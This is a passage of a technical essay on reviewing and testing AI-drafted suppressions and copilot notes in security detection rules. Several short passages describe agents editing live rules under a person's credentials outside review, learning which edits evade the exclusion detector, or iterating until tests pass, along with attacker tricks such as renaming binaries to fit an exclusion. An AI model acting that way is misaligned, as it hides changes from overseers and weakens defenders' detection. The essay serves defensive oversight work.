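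In its ScreenConnect case, the agent changes one rule file on a new branch whose name includes the case number. The commit message lists the case, user, machine and purpose. According to the runbook, teams should make one rule change per commit and document the original false positive pattern, the business justification, the expected impact and a review or expiry date.

The reviewers then have a checklist with five points:

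- The exclusion doesn't create blind spots.
- It is specific to the false positive pattern.
- It isn't overly broad, for example by covering an entire subnet.
- The rule still detects actual threats.
- A temporary exclusion has an expiry date.

A reviewer can check the points about subnets and expiry by reading the diff, but needs tests or a good knowledge of the network to find blind spots and confirm that detection still works. An author can avoid giving an expiry date by not describing an exclusion as temporary.

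Some of the runbook's example exclusions lack a reason or an end date. The ScreenConnect exclusion has no expiry. The exclusion for newly deployed IT software has both a reason and an end date. The one that exempts a finance service account between 2 and 4 o'clock has a reason but no end date or time zone. The exclusion for a whole development subnet has neither a reason nor a date in the rule text.

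The detection engineer reviews the technical side, the SOC lead reviews the operational effect, and the security architect reviews "high-risk changes", which the runbook doesn't define. The automation file that deploys the rules doesn't include any of these approvals. It runs the checks and deploys whatever reaches the main branch, so a team has to require approval in the repository's settings. A separate problem is deciding who should count as an approver when an agent wrote the change.

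The record also lacks details that matter for AI-written changes. The runbook's settings file names the model that the agent uses, but neither the sample commit message nor the list of pull request contents includes it. The record doesn't list an owner, and its evidence is a link to a case instead of a list of alerts.

Even the runbook's suggested audit for recent tunings can fail. It searches commit messages for "tune" in lower case, but Git's search is case-sensitive by default and the sample message begins with "Tune". The search would miss the runbook's own example unless the merge created another commit whose message included the branch name. Searching on a required field would be more reliable.

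### Why knowledge edits fit badly

A copilot's notes are text, so Git can store them and show how they changed. But a reviewer learns much less from a diff of the notes than from a diff of a rule.

A reviewer reading the note "The finance team uses this tool" can't tell whether the finance team includes contractors or the service account that runs its reports, or whether "this tool" means a signed program or any file with the same name. The note also doesn't specify which rules it applies to or how long it remains true. The copilot has to decide all this each time it reads the note, and may decide differently the next time.

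The effect of a note can also change when nobody edits it. Red Canary's agent gives specific instructions priority over generic feedback, so a new instruction could change how the agent applies an old one without changing the old one's history. Switching to a new model may change how the agent applies every note. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the year to upgrade to an agentic AI SOC* advises teams to treat prompts as code, with version control and tests. Version control preserves the wording, but the team also needs to record the model version and treat a new model as a change to all the notes. The team can then use tests to estimate what has changed.

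Past cases are even harder to track in version control. The copilot in Elastic's own SOC reads the last 30 days of closures, so it could reach different verdicts on identical alerts on different days without any commit. Lopes warns that if analysts handled the earlier cases badly, retrieving them is worse than having no precedent.

A team can at least save each verdict with the IDs of the cases the copilot read. Elastic does part of this by prompting its Pattern Finder to link to any past case with exactly the same type of activity. A stricter option is to let the copilot read only closures that a second person has confirmed. Each closure would then be a proposed knowledge edit that someone could reject, but the team would have much more to review.

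The simplest way to improve written notes is to keep them as plain text files in the repository. Lopes recommends this for runbooks, with one file per rule at a fixed path that includes the rule's ID, so that an agent loads the right file instead of searching a wiki. Elastic's investigation guides have a similar advantage because each belongs to one rule. However, the model still decides which of that rule's alerts a sentence in the notes applies to.

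A structured entry narrows this further:

```yaml
note: The backup tool runs its jobs as encoded PowerShell scripts.
applies_when:
  rule: 5b1e0c7a
  HostGroup: 'backup-servers'
  ParentImage: 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\backupagent.exe'
permitted_effect: lower the priority
owner: hkessler
expires: 2026-12-31
```

Ordinary software compares `applies_when` with the alert and passes the note to the copilot only if every field matches, so the copilot would not see this note while judging the laptop alert. Software also has to enforce `permitted_effect`, for example by refusing to let the copilot close an alert because of this note. The copilot can still misread the sentence, but a reviewer can see which alerts a misreading could affect.

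If the same lesson keeps coming up, the team can turn it into an exclusion in the rule. Lopes argues that any logic the rule can express belongs in the rule, because closing alerts automatically elsewhere amounts to a second detection layer without version control or review. He would allow automatic closing only when it depends on facts that the detection engine can't look up when the rule runs, such as whether a change ticket exists. The Investigation Agent in Elastic's pipeline already ends its report with a suggested rule improvement, which could be a starting point for a pull request.

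However, promoting a lesson to an exclusion prevents the alert from appearing at all, so the copilot can't weigh any other evidence about it. When a copilot instead closes an alert because of a note, the alert still exists and someone can find it later. So a lesson should become an exclusion only if its conditions are as narrow as those in the record above, no matter how often it has come up.

### Changes made outside the repository

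Many suppressions never go through a pull request because the product's own console is faster. In Elastic's product, an analyst can add an exclusion directly from an alert. According to Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions*, the comment and expiry date are optional, and the analyst can put the exclusion in a list shared by several rules and close all existing alerts that match it. Splunk's tuning mode runs a rule over past data, lists the field values that produce the most noise, and adds "NOT" conditions to the search as an engineer selects values. This shows the effect of a change better than a plain Git diff would.

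AI agents can also use these paths. Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* shows coding agents creating rules in the live platform and warns that such agents often have the full permissions of the person running them. If the agent uses that person's credentials, the platform's log may attribute the change to the person.

Some consoles keep reasonable records of changes. Red Canary's audit log shows who changed an instruction, what changed and when. An administrator can also mark a draft "Needs Review" so that the agent ignores it for now. But giving a reason for a change is optional, and an administrator can create and activate an instruction without a second person.

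A team can close these paths by making the repository the only source of changes. In the setup that Elastic's *DaC Concept and Workflows* describes, nobody should edit rules in the platform, and the next update from the repository overwrites any rules that differ from it. To enforce this, the team can give write access only to the account that runs deployments. But Elastic requires full privileges on its security feature to create an exclusion, so taking those privileges away from analysts would probably also stop them from doing other work in that feature.

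Deployment doesn't necessarily overwrite live changes quickly. The deployment job in Forte and Ignatovych's guide runs only when someone merges a change to a rule file. NVISO keeps exclusions as rows in spreadsheet-like files, with an optional column for a ticket number. Some files apply to many rules, while in others each row names the one rule it applies to. NVISO's script deletes live entries that are missing from the repository, but the pipeline runs it only on lists that someone has just changed there. An address that an analyst or an agent added to the live list of scanners could therefore stay until someone next edits that list in the repository, which may be months later.

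Overwriting the live configuration can also destroy the evidence that an unreviewed exclusion ever existed. It is better to have a scheduled job export the live rules and exclusions into a copy of the repository and save the Git diff before overwriting anything. Someone can then write a proper record for each unexplained exclusion or delete it, and search the logs for the period when it was live.

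The comparison can also miss changes. Forte and Ignatovych describe an export option that includes only rules the customer created, which would leave out exclusions added to Elastic's own rules. According to Elastic's *Core Component* guide to version control, the repository tools may not support some settings available in the console. If an agent adds an exclusion and removes it between two comparisons, only the platform's audit log could show that the exclusion existed.

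Repository-only deployment causes the most trouble in an emergency. If a software update at 3 a.m. makes one rule raise thousands of alerts an hour while the only available reviewer is asleep, analysts have to look for real attacks among those alerts until someone approves an exclusion. A sensible exception is to allow a narrow console exclusion that expires within hours and has a comment naming the incident. An exclusion that needs to last longer should require a pull request the next day.

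The deployment job needs to account for these emergency changes, because an unrelated merge could otherwise overwrite the exclusion and bring back the flood. Elastic warns that changes flowing in both directions can be overwritten unintentionally, and recommends keeping backup exports. NVISO warns against deleting and re-uploading a whole exclusion list in Microsoft's SIEM, because new data can take up to five minutes to arrive and the list may be empty when rules run in the meantime.

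Sometimes a team urgently needs to remove a suppression, for instance when investigators discover that it is hiding an intruder's activity. The team can let one person do this in the console without waiting for approval, since a mistake would produce extra alerts, which analysts would notice.

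## Automated tests for exclusions and knowledge edits

When a suppression arrives as a pull request, software can test it before a reviewer opens it. A typical pipeline checks the syntax, replays records of known attacks and runs a backtest. Software can also analyse the text of the rule. Some teams also carry out real attack techniques on a test machine, which is called attack emulation.

The table below shows these tests applied to the two backup-tool filters, one that matches on a bare filename and a strict one that covers only the backup servers. The backtest uses the 1,201 alerts that analysts closed as benign, including the one from the intruder's laptop.

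| Test | Filename filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Passes | Passes |
| Replay of an ordinary attack record | Alert still appears | Alert still appears |
| Backtest over 30 days | Removes 1,201 alerts | Removes 1,200 alerts |
| Emulation with a renamed program on a laptop | No alert | Alert appears |
| Analysis of the rule text | Any user can satisfy the exclusion | Only a privileged user can satisfy it |

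A pipeline that stopped after the backtest would rate the filename filter slightly higher.

### Syntax checks

A syntax check confirms that the file parses, has the required parts and converts into a query the SIEM accepts. *RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes Splunk rules and checks them in Splunk's dry-run mode, which finds syntax errors without running the search.

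These checks catch common mistakes by language models, but a valid rule can still be a bad one. Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, asked several models to write Sigma rules from descriptions and hints. One task was to detect the program `curl.exe` reading local files through a `file:///` address. The model gpt-oss:20b wrote a rule that looked for `file:///` but left out the condition that the program must be curl. The rule scored 10 out of 10 for syntax and 10 for using suitable fields, but only 4 for selectivity. (A language model gave the selectivity score, but anyone can see the missing condition by comparing the two rules.)

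If a model leaves a condition out of an exclusion, people are less likely to notice than if it leaves one out of the selection, because the rule produces fewer alerts instead of more. For example, dropping the `HostGroup` line from the strict filter would exempt the backup tool on every computer in the company, and the file would still pass the syntax check.

A check on field names is more useful here. Davaslioglu and Kompella compare each rule's fields with those that normally exist for its log source. Such a check would probably flag `GrandparentImage` and `HostGroup` in the strict filter, since many log sources don't supply them. If nobody notices the missing fields, the result depends on the query language. In a Splunk search using `NOT`, the filter would never match and the 40 daily alerts would continue. In a language that treats missing values as SQL does, the filter would behave as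 if the two missing conditions were always met, so it would exempt the backup tool on every computer. The remaining tests should therefore run on the converted query in the SIEM, with real log records, and not on the Sigma text alone.

### Replaying known attacks

In a replay test, the pipeline runs the changed rule over stored log records from an attack and fails the change if no alert appears. For the PowerShell rule, the stored record might show a Word document starting an encoded command. Both filters would pass this test because neither excludes commands started from Word.

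Replay catches gross errors. If an agent had taken the ScreenConnect comment literally and excluded every computer except one, an attack record from any other computer would have exposed the mistake. But people usually collect attack records when they write the rule, long before anyone proposes the exclusion, so the records rarely include events that barely match the exclusion or barely fall outside it.

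A better test builds a new attack record from the exclusion itself:

1. Take the stored record of the Word document starting encoded PowerShell on a laptop.
2. List the fields that the proposed filter uses.
3. For each field, decide whether an ordinary user of that laptop could arrange the value the filter asks for.
4. Change those fields to match the filter and leave the others alone.
5. Run the rule. An alert must still appear.

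With the filename filter, the parent program becomes `C:\Users\anna\Downloads\backupagent.exe`, the filter matches and the test fails. With the strict filter, the record stays unchanged and the alert appears, because an ordinary user can't write to the program's folder, make the Windows service manager start a program of their choosing, or move the laptop into the group of backup servers.

The agent that proposed the exclusion shouldn't write this test. If it has concluded that anything called `backupagent.exe` is the backup tool, it will probably give the attacker's program some other name. A fixed script avoids that problem.

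### Why a backtest favours suppression

Some vendors already backtest AI-written rules. According to Help Net Security's *Mars Security brings threat intelligence to detection in real time* (2026), Mars Security's product drafts a rule from a published threat report and tests it on the customer's logs from the previous 30 days. It reports how many matches it found and how many were false positives, and a person then accepts or dismisses the rule.

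Those two numbers are helpful for a new rule, where the main fear is a flood of alerts. They are less helpful for an exclusion. The backtest can always count the noise that an exclusion removes, because benign matches are plentiful, but it can count a lost detection only if an attack took place during the period, the rule caught it and an analyst labelled it correctly. In the Illinois data, about one alert in 13,000 was a true attack, so most rules will have no labelled attack in a 30-day window.

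A broader exclusion removes at least as many alerts as a narrower one it contains, so it scores at least as well in a backtest unless one of the extra alerts it removes is labelled as an attack. In the example, one of the extra alerts was an attack, but an analyst had closed it as benign, so the backtest counts it as another false positive removed.

A clean history proves little about whether an exclusion is safe. Suppose a backtest finds that a proposed exclusion covers 300 past matches, all benign. If each match has the same independent probability *p* of being malicious, the probability of 300 benign matches in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.00994. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, here 3/300. The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that less than about 1 per cent of matches are malicious.

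The rule matches the backup tool 40 times a day, or 14,600 times a year. If 1 per cent of those matches were malicious, that would be 146 a year. The true number may well be zero, but the backtest can't show whether it is zero or high enough to be disastrous.

Higher volume doesn't help. At 40 matches a day over *d* days, the limit on the malicious share is 3/(40*d*), and multiplying by 14,600 gives 1,095/*d* malicious matches a year. The 40 cancels out:

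| Length of clean history | Matches at 40 a day | Upper limit on malicious share | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 days | 300 | 1% | 146 |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 0.25% | about 37 |
| 1 year | 14,600 | 0.02% | 3 |
| 3 years | 43,800 | 0.007% | 1 |

A rule with 4,000 matches a day would have a far lower percentage but the same yearly limit. So when an agent argues for an exclusion because thousands of matches were benign, its evidence is weaker than it appears.

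Even these limits assume that the matches are independent and that the future resembles the past, and neither assumption really holds. The 1,200 matches come from one backup tool running the same jobs on the same four servers, so they are closer to one observation repeated many times than to independent evidence. An intruder who learns of the exclusion can also exploit it, so the malicious share may rise because the team made the change, and no amount of past data can bound that increase.

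A backtest is still worth running, but it shouldn't report only a total. The pipeline should group the removed alerts by fields that the exclusion doesn't mention, such as the parent program's folder and the type of computer. For the filename filter, this would give two rows: 1,200 alerts from the backup program's own folder on four servers, and one from a downloads folder on a laptop. To avoid favouring broad filters, the pipeline can also ask for the narrowest one that removes, say, 99 per cent of the noise. The strict filter would win because it is narrower and still removes 1,200 of the 1,201 alerts.

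### Attack emulation

Attack emulation tests more than a replay does because the real logging agent must collect the attack's records, the SIEM must store them under its own field names, and the converted query must match them before an alert appears.

Wang and colleagues tested RulePilot's rules against emulated attacks. They ran 61 tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks, on a Windows 10 virtual machine and collected 229,968 log records. They then ran the rules as Splunk searches and compared the results with the records the attacks had produced. Precision is the share of retrieved records that came from an attack, and recall is the share of attack records that the rules retrieved.

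| Attacker's aim | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Running malicious code | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Stealing credentials | 1.000 | 0.450 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.600 | 0.214 |

The credential rules raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the attack records, so they would have passed a false-alarm test on a month of logs without attacks. Results were worst for privilege escalation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions the agent worked from, which covered what the malware did but not the signs it leaves in logs. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so current agents may do better. The rules were also new detections, not exclusions.

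A standard emulation wouldn't distinguish the two backup-tool filters, because a scripted test for encoded PowerShell would normally start it from a command prompt, and both versions of the rule would alert. The team needs a variant in which an ordinary user copies a harmless program into the downloads folder, renames it `backupagent.exe` and starts PowerShell from it. The filename filter would suppress the alert in that test.

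The team should then run another variant with administrator rights on a test machine in the backup-server group, replacing the real program. The strict filter also suppresses the alert here. The team accepts this gap in exchange for 1,200 fewer alerts a month, and it can check whether a different rule detects someone replacing the backup program.

Elastic describes coding agents that write rules and immediately test them on emulated attack data. In its example, an agent wrote two rules for an attack through the Notepad++ editor, and both the rules and the data came from the same intrusion. The agent then wrote a broader query that excludes directories it treats as benign. Emulated data would test those exclusions only if the emulated attacker had worked from an excluded directory.

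### Detecting exclusions in the rule text

Text analysis requires no logs, so it can run before the slower tests. It can also spot a suppression in a pull request with a harmless-sounding title.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran built such a test to find exclusions in the history of the SigmaHQ rules. It compares two versions of a rule and uses no language model or trained component, so the same pair always gives the same answer. It starts by breaking each version into predicates. A predicate is one test on one field, such as `ParentImage` ending in `\backupagent.exe`, and it may hold a list of values. The test then counts three things in each version:

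- *E*ₚ, the number of distinct predicates that the rule uses to exclude records
- *E*ᵥ, the number of values inside those predicates
- *S*ₚ, the number of predicates that select records, ignoring any that match everything

The revision adds an exclusion if *S*ₚ does not grow and either *E*ₚ grows, or *E*ₚ stays the same and *E*ᵥ grows. The condition on *S*ₚ is needed because rule-writers often add an exclusion along with new coverage. In one SigmaHQ revision, a maintainer extended a rule to another Windows event and excluded that event's records when a field was empty. The number of excluding predicates rose from zero to one, but the rule detected more than before.

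Applied to the PowerShell rule, the definition gives these results:

| Revision | *E*ₚ | *E*ᵥ | *S*ₚ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the filename filter | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 2 | Exclusion added |
| Add the strict filter | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 | Exclusion added |
| Add another program name to the filename filter | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Exclusion added |
| Delete `HostGroup` from the strict filter | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Exclusion withdrawn |
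| Require `HostGroup: 'laptops'` in the selection | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | No change to exclusions |

The test handles the additions correctly, including a new name in an existing list. Structural comparison misses 503 of the 1,642 exclusions (31 per cent) that the test found in SigmaHQ because they add names to existing lists.

The last two rows are wrong for a reviewer's purposes. Deleting `HostGroup` from the strict filter makes the exclusion cover more computers, because all the conditions in a filter block must hold. The test only counts conditions, so it reports the opposite. Requiring a laptop in the selection silences the rule on every server without any exclusion. The counts also can't rank exclusions by size, since the strict filter has more conditions than the filename filter but covers far less.

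Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe three limitations of their test. When a maintainer replaces several specific exclusions with one broad one, the counts fall and the test reports a withdrawal. In one case, a wildcard over a program's whole directory replaced two named programs. When a maintainer removes one exclusion and adds another in the same revision, the counts don't change. Removing duplicate spellings of a Windows path that differ only in capitalization also looks like a withdrawal, although the same activity is still excluded. The first limitation matters most for AI-written changes, because a language model asked to tidy a long list might well replace several entries with a wildcard.

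To measure accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the commit messages. Of the 58 revisions that the test flagged and he could classify, 48 were exclusions, giving a precision of 0.828 (95 per cent interval 0.711 to 0.904). Recall was about 0.911, an estimate scaled up from a few errors in small groups. He could not classify 27 of the 120 from the diff alone. No second person checked his labels, and he discussed 15 of them with an AI assistant.

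These figures are good enough for labelling pull requests so that reviewers look for a suppression, but not for letting unlabelled changes through unread. The test would miss about one exclusion in eleven, an estimate based on edits by people who didn't know about the test. An agent that gets feedback from the pipeline could learn which forms of an edit don't get labelled.

### Comparing the logic of two versions

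Long and Evans compare rule versions differently, and their method would catch the two errors in the last table. They convert each rule into a tree whose branches are AND, OR and NOT. Each leaf is a single test on a field, marked to show whether it sits under a NOT. They flatten nested branches of the same kind and put their contents in a standard order, so that reformatting a rule doesn't count as a change.

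An algorithm then matches the old tree to the new one:

1. It pairs identical leaves that occur only once in each tree.
2. It pairs branches whose leaves largely correspond.
3. It uses those branches to pair identical leaves that occur several times.
4. It pairs leaves that are nearly the same, such as two lists that differ by one entry.

The change consists of the nodes that have no partner in the other version. Long and Evans demonstrate this on a Sigma rule for encoded PowerShell. All 13 nodes of the old version had a partner, but two nodes of the new version did not, an AND and a requirement that the command line contain the text `JAB`. The rule's author had tightened one part of the selection, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's test would not count as an added exclusion.

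The tree comparison shows what changed but not whether the rule now catches less. Long and Evans define their categories by the form of the edit and say explicitly that the categories don't describe its effect on matched events. About 36 per cent of the logic changes in SigmaHQ altered only values and received no structural label. Their distance score is also a weak warning sign, because inserting an AND, OR or NOT adds 3.0 to the score, while changing the values in a leaf adds at most 0.8. A harmless reorganisation can therefore score higher than the one-line exemption of `taskhostw.exe` from the credential theft rule.

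Long and Evans gave GPT-5 both versions of each changed rule and asked it to identify the purpose of the change. It classed 30.2 per cent of the SigmaHQ changes as false-positive reduction. It found insufficient evidence to classify 16.5 per cent of the SigmaHQ changes and 34.6 per cent of the changes to Splunk's public rules. The model's answers were mostly consistent with each other and with the tree comparison, but consistent answers can still be wrong, and for some changes the rule text doesn't contain enough information to tell. For example, one revision moved a rule about Windows Defender settings from registry events to Defender's own log. Whether that narrows the rule depends on which of the two logs an organisation collects.

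A pipeline can sensibly use both methods. The tree comparison finds every place where the logic changed, and the exclusion test labels the clearest cases. A backtest on the organisation's own logs then shows which alerts the change removes.

### Who could satisfy the exclusion

Detecting an exclusion says nothing about how dangerous it is. For exclusions on file paths, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose two questions that software can answer from the text. Could a process without special privileges satisfy the exclusion? And does it name one file, or something broader, such as a directory tree? They classified 5,336 path values from SigmaHQ:

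| | Unprivileged process can satisfy it | Requires privilege |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| **Names a specific file** | 50.5% | 18.4% |

(The remaining 5.5 per cent fall outside these four groups.) They would start a review with the 657 values (12.3 per cent) that are broad and open to anyone, and leave alone the 18.4 per cent that are narrow and protected. A team could also use these groups to help decide how much review a new change needs.

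The path in the strict filter is narrow and requires privilege. Anyone can match the filename filter, but it names a specific file, so it would not be among the first exclusions to review. That order makes sense for an old collection of thousands of exclusions, where a reviewer has to start somewhere. The team can be stricter with a new proposal because the agent can supply the full path.

The excluded path has to be complete. In Sigma, `endswith` and `contains` match regardless of what comes before the text. An exclusion for paths ending in `\Windows\System32\csrss.exe` therefore covers more than the protected system folder, because a user can create folders called `Windows` and `System32` inside a temporary directory and put a program called `csrss.exe` there. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran count such values as open to anyone. An agent told to avoid bare filenames might produce this kind of path,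 so the check should cover how the rule matches the path as well as the path itself.

Broad exclusions can also hide attacks even when exploiting them requires privilege. One SigmaHQ rule alerts when a program loads a component for handling Windows shadow copies. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for everything under the two `Program Files` folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace these with the exact applications they run. An intruder with administrator rights can put a program in either folder and load the component without triggering the rule.

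The privilege question is less useful for some rules than for others. An intruder who reads credentials from LSASS usually has administrator rights already, so limiting an exclusion to a protected path is much less of a barrier for that rule than for a rule about a malicious document. Windows also lets a program with enough access to another process name that process as the parent of one it starts, so `ParentImage` isn't certain proof of what started a program. The text check can't detect either problem, which is another reason to emulate the attack.

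The classification also considers each path on its own. If the filename filter had a `HostGroup` condition for the backup servers, an intruder would first need to reach one of those servers, but the filename would still count as open to anyone. Command lines need separate treatment, since attackers write their own. Checking the text can't establish that the excluded activity is benign, because that depends on the organisation.

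Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest another check that would report in the pull request whether the rule is the only one covering its ATT&CK technique. Software can work this out from the labels on the rules, but authors add those labels by hand and nobody verifies them. One SigmaHQ rule about failed access to the Windows service database carries the label for a technique in which attackers list open windows. About 11 per cent of the rules have no technique label. The check can flag a rule that appears to be the last one for a technique, but if it reports that three other rules cover the technique, the reviewer needs to look at those rules.

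### How vendors validate AI-drafted rules

Companies that let AI systems draft rules describe many of the same steps. Expel, which monitors security for its customers, has an agent that responds to new kinds of alert from other vendors' products. Godgart (2026) explains in *New Ruxie power-up* that the agent may write a rule, modify one, merge similar rules or recommend tuning. A validation tool corrects formatting errors, and each rule must pass "syntax and efficacy tests" before an expert reviews it. Godgart doesn't explain what the efficacy tests measure.

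Merging rules needs its own test. If two rules each have a selection and a filter, the merged rule may apply both filters to both selections. An exclusion that was harmless in one rule could then hide what the other used to catch, even though nobody proposed a new exclusion. Replaying the attack records of both original rules on the merged rule would reveal some of these cases.

Mitiga's *Turning an Attacker's Toolkit on Our Own Detections* describes a system in which several agents draft rules, validate them "adversarially" and test them on real customer data, with people still involved. The adversarial step is the most important one for an exclusion, provided that the attacking agent can see the exclusion and tries to get an attack through it.

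In Sigma-Hunter's intended workflow, an analyst checks the drafted rule's fields against the local logs, runs the rule on historical data, tunes its filters or allowlists and then sends it for review. Because the analyst adds these exclusions after the historical run, a team that follows this order has to run the attack tests again on the final version. Otherwise, nobody will have tested the exclusions, which are the part of the rule most likely to hide an attack.

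RulePilot's agent runs a draft on live Splunk data and adjusts the filters until the results fit the goal. This is a good way to write a working rule. For an exclusion, though, an agent that can rerun the tests as often as it likes may end up with whatever wording passes them. The team should keep some attack records where the agent can't read them and use those only for the final check.

### Regression sets for knowledge edits

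Knowledge edits are harder to test than exclusions, because a copilot's verdict on the same alert can vary and a single sentence in its notes can affect alerts that the author never thought about. A team can test a knowledge edit by running the copilot on a fixed set of labelled cases before and after the edit. Software developers call this a regression test because it shows whether something that used to work has stopped working.

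A test set for the note "Encoded PowerShell from the backup tool is expected" needs some cases that the note is supposed to change, some attacks that look similar, and some cases from unrelated rules. Analysts should label them without seeing the copilot's verdict. Everything except the note has to stay fixed, including the model version, the other notes and any past cases that the copilot retrieves. The labelled cases must not be among those past cases, or the copilot could look up the answers.

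With invented numbers, ten runs of each case might give this:

| Case | Correct verdict | Wrong before the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup tool on a backup server | Benign | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| `backupagent.exe` in a laptop's downloads folder | Attack | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Word document starts encoded PowerShell | Attack | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The team should count the two kinds of error separately. Genuine backup alerts outnumber the laptop alert by 1,200 to one, so weighting each case by how often it occurs would make the note look very successful, which is the same bias the backtest has.

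A single run could easily have missed the problem. If the copilot wrongly closes a certain attack in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing the error at least once is only 41 per cent in five runs, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95 per cent. Most of the repeats should therefore be of attack cases. Running the copilot twice with the old notes also helps, since any difference between those two runs comes from chance.

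The team should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose that the set has 100 attacks, and the copilot wrongly closes six of them before the edit and nine after it. It might have missed four in both versions, caught two that it used to miss, and missed five that it used to catch. Only the seven attacks whose outcome changed are evidence about the edit's effect. If the edit made no difference, each of the seven would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45 per cent of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The rise from six to nine therefore doesn't show that the edit made the copilot worse overall.

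But someone should still read the five. If they all involve programs named like backup tools, the cause is obvious regardless of the statistical result. If they have nothing in common and nothing to do with backups, the team can rerun them to see whether the difference disappears.

Testing a one-sentence change with ten runs of 100 cases under two versions takes 2,000 investigations. The structured notes from the previous section reduce that number, because the pipeline can first run their `applies_when` conditions over stored alerts, without a language model, and list which alerts would load the note. For the backup note, that list would contain the 1,200 alerts from the backup servers and not the one from the laptop. The copilot then needs to judge only the cases that would load the note. A free-text note that the copilot always reads could affect every case in the set.

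The mix of test cases limits what the result shows. A regression set dominated by one website scan, like the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, would be a weak test of a note on PowerShell. Even if the copilot correctly handles 50 varied attack cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent by the rule of three, and that assumes the next attack resembles the ones in the set.

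## What a human reviewer can and cannot judge

Tests can show which alerts an exclusion removes and whether particular attacks still raise an alert, but a reviewer has to decide whether the result is acceptable. That decision depends on four questions, and the diff alone is not enough to answer any of them fully.

| Question | What the diff shows | What needs knowledge of the environment | What needs a test result |
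|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity benign here? | Only the author's stated reason | Who runs the program, where and why | Which alerts match, but not whether they were harmless |
| Is the scope minimal? | Bare filenames, wildcards, missing conditions | Where the program is supposed to run | Whether a narrower filter removes nearly as many alerts |
| Could an attacker fit inside it? | Often, whether an ordinary user can meet the conditions | Who has administrator rights on the exempt computers | Whether an emulated attack raises an alert |
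| What else covers the behaviour? | Nothing | Which logs the organisation collects | Whether other rules catch the same attack |

Whether the activity is benign depends on facts that the rule file doesn't contain. In the backup-tool example, the backup administrator knows which computers have the program and whether it should start encoded PowerShell at all, but the detection engineer who reviews the change may not. Asking the administrator whether the program ever runs on laptops would probably expose the intruder's alert among the 1,201 that analysts closed as benign.

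A reviewer can judge part of a filter's scope by reading the filter. The filename filter clearly has no path and no list of machines. Omissions are harder to notice in a filter that already looks careful. The strict filter, for example, still exempts every encoded command that the backup program starts, at any hour. If the program always uses the same command line, a narrower filter may be possible, but the reviewer has to check the log records to find out.

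The diff is most useful for judging whether an attacker could meet the exclusion's conditions, because a path often shows whether an ordinary user could write there. But requiring administrator rights offers little protection if the whole help desk has those rights on the backup servers.

The reviewer has to look beyond the changed file to find out what else covers the behaviour. Of 1,339 exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could link to an ATT&CK technique, 71 were on the only rule for that technique. For the others, at least one more rule had the same label, but that rule might contain the same exclusion. If two PowerShell rules both exempt `backupagent.exe` by name, an intruder who uses that name avoids both. Replaying the attack against every rule, not just the changed one, would reveal this.

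### How often the diff is not enough

The most direct evidence on what a person can tell from a diff comes from the hand labelling that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used to check their exclusion test. The rater couldn't classify 27 of the 120 SigmaHQ revisions, or 22.5 per cent. He also had an easier task than a reviewer, because he only had to decide whether a revision added an exclusion, not whether the exclusion was safe.

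The cases he couldn't decide were more common among revisions that the software hadn't flagged as exclusions. Calculating from the published counts gives 19 undecided cases among the 54 unflagged revisions (35 per cent) and 8 among the 66 flagged ones (12 per cent). An automatic label on a pull request would therefore be missing from many of the changes that people find hardest to judge.

The sample deliberately included many unusual edits, so the 22.5 per cent is not an estimate for all rule changes. For instance, 15 revisions came from a group of several thousand and 15 from a group of fewer than a hundred. A second rater might have found more or fewer cases unclear. A reviewer also normally has the commit message, and often the case behind the change, which the rater did not. The messages might not have helped much, though. Among 1,203 exclusions that the researchers could match to a single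 commit, only 30.9 per cent had a subject line with a word that suggested a reason, such as "benign" or "noisy".

People wrote all of these changes. An AI system would usually give a longer explanation, which could make a reviewer more confident without making the diff any clearer.

A reviewer who can't judge a proposal should be able to record that. The rater had an "unclear" category, but a reviewer with a queue to clear may feel that they must either approve or reject. A review form could offer "cannot tell from this evidence" and treat it as a refusal until someone supplies what is missing. Refusal is the safer default because everybody can see the noise that continues for another day, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years.

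### How people review AI-written changes

Studies of people reviewing AI-written pull requests concern ordinary software, not exclusions. The largest survey cited here, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covered 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, of whom 78.2 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes by people and by AI systems.

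| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would approve mainly on their own reasoning through critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

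These answers suggest that reviewers know they should be more careful with AI-written changes, but nobody observed whether they are. Even for AI-written changes, more than half chose an option other than blocking when they were left uncertain. One option was to approve the change and document the uncertainty, but with an exclusion, that note might go unread for years.

When reviewing AI-written changes, the respondents also relied less on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who prompted the AI and on whether the change was small. But size is a poor guide to how dangerous an exclusion is. For example, the 2021 exemption of `taskhostw.exe` from the credential theft rule added one line.

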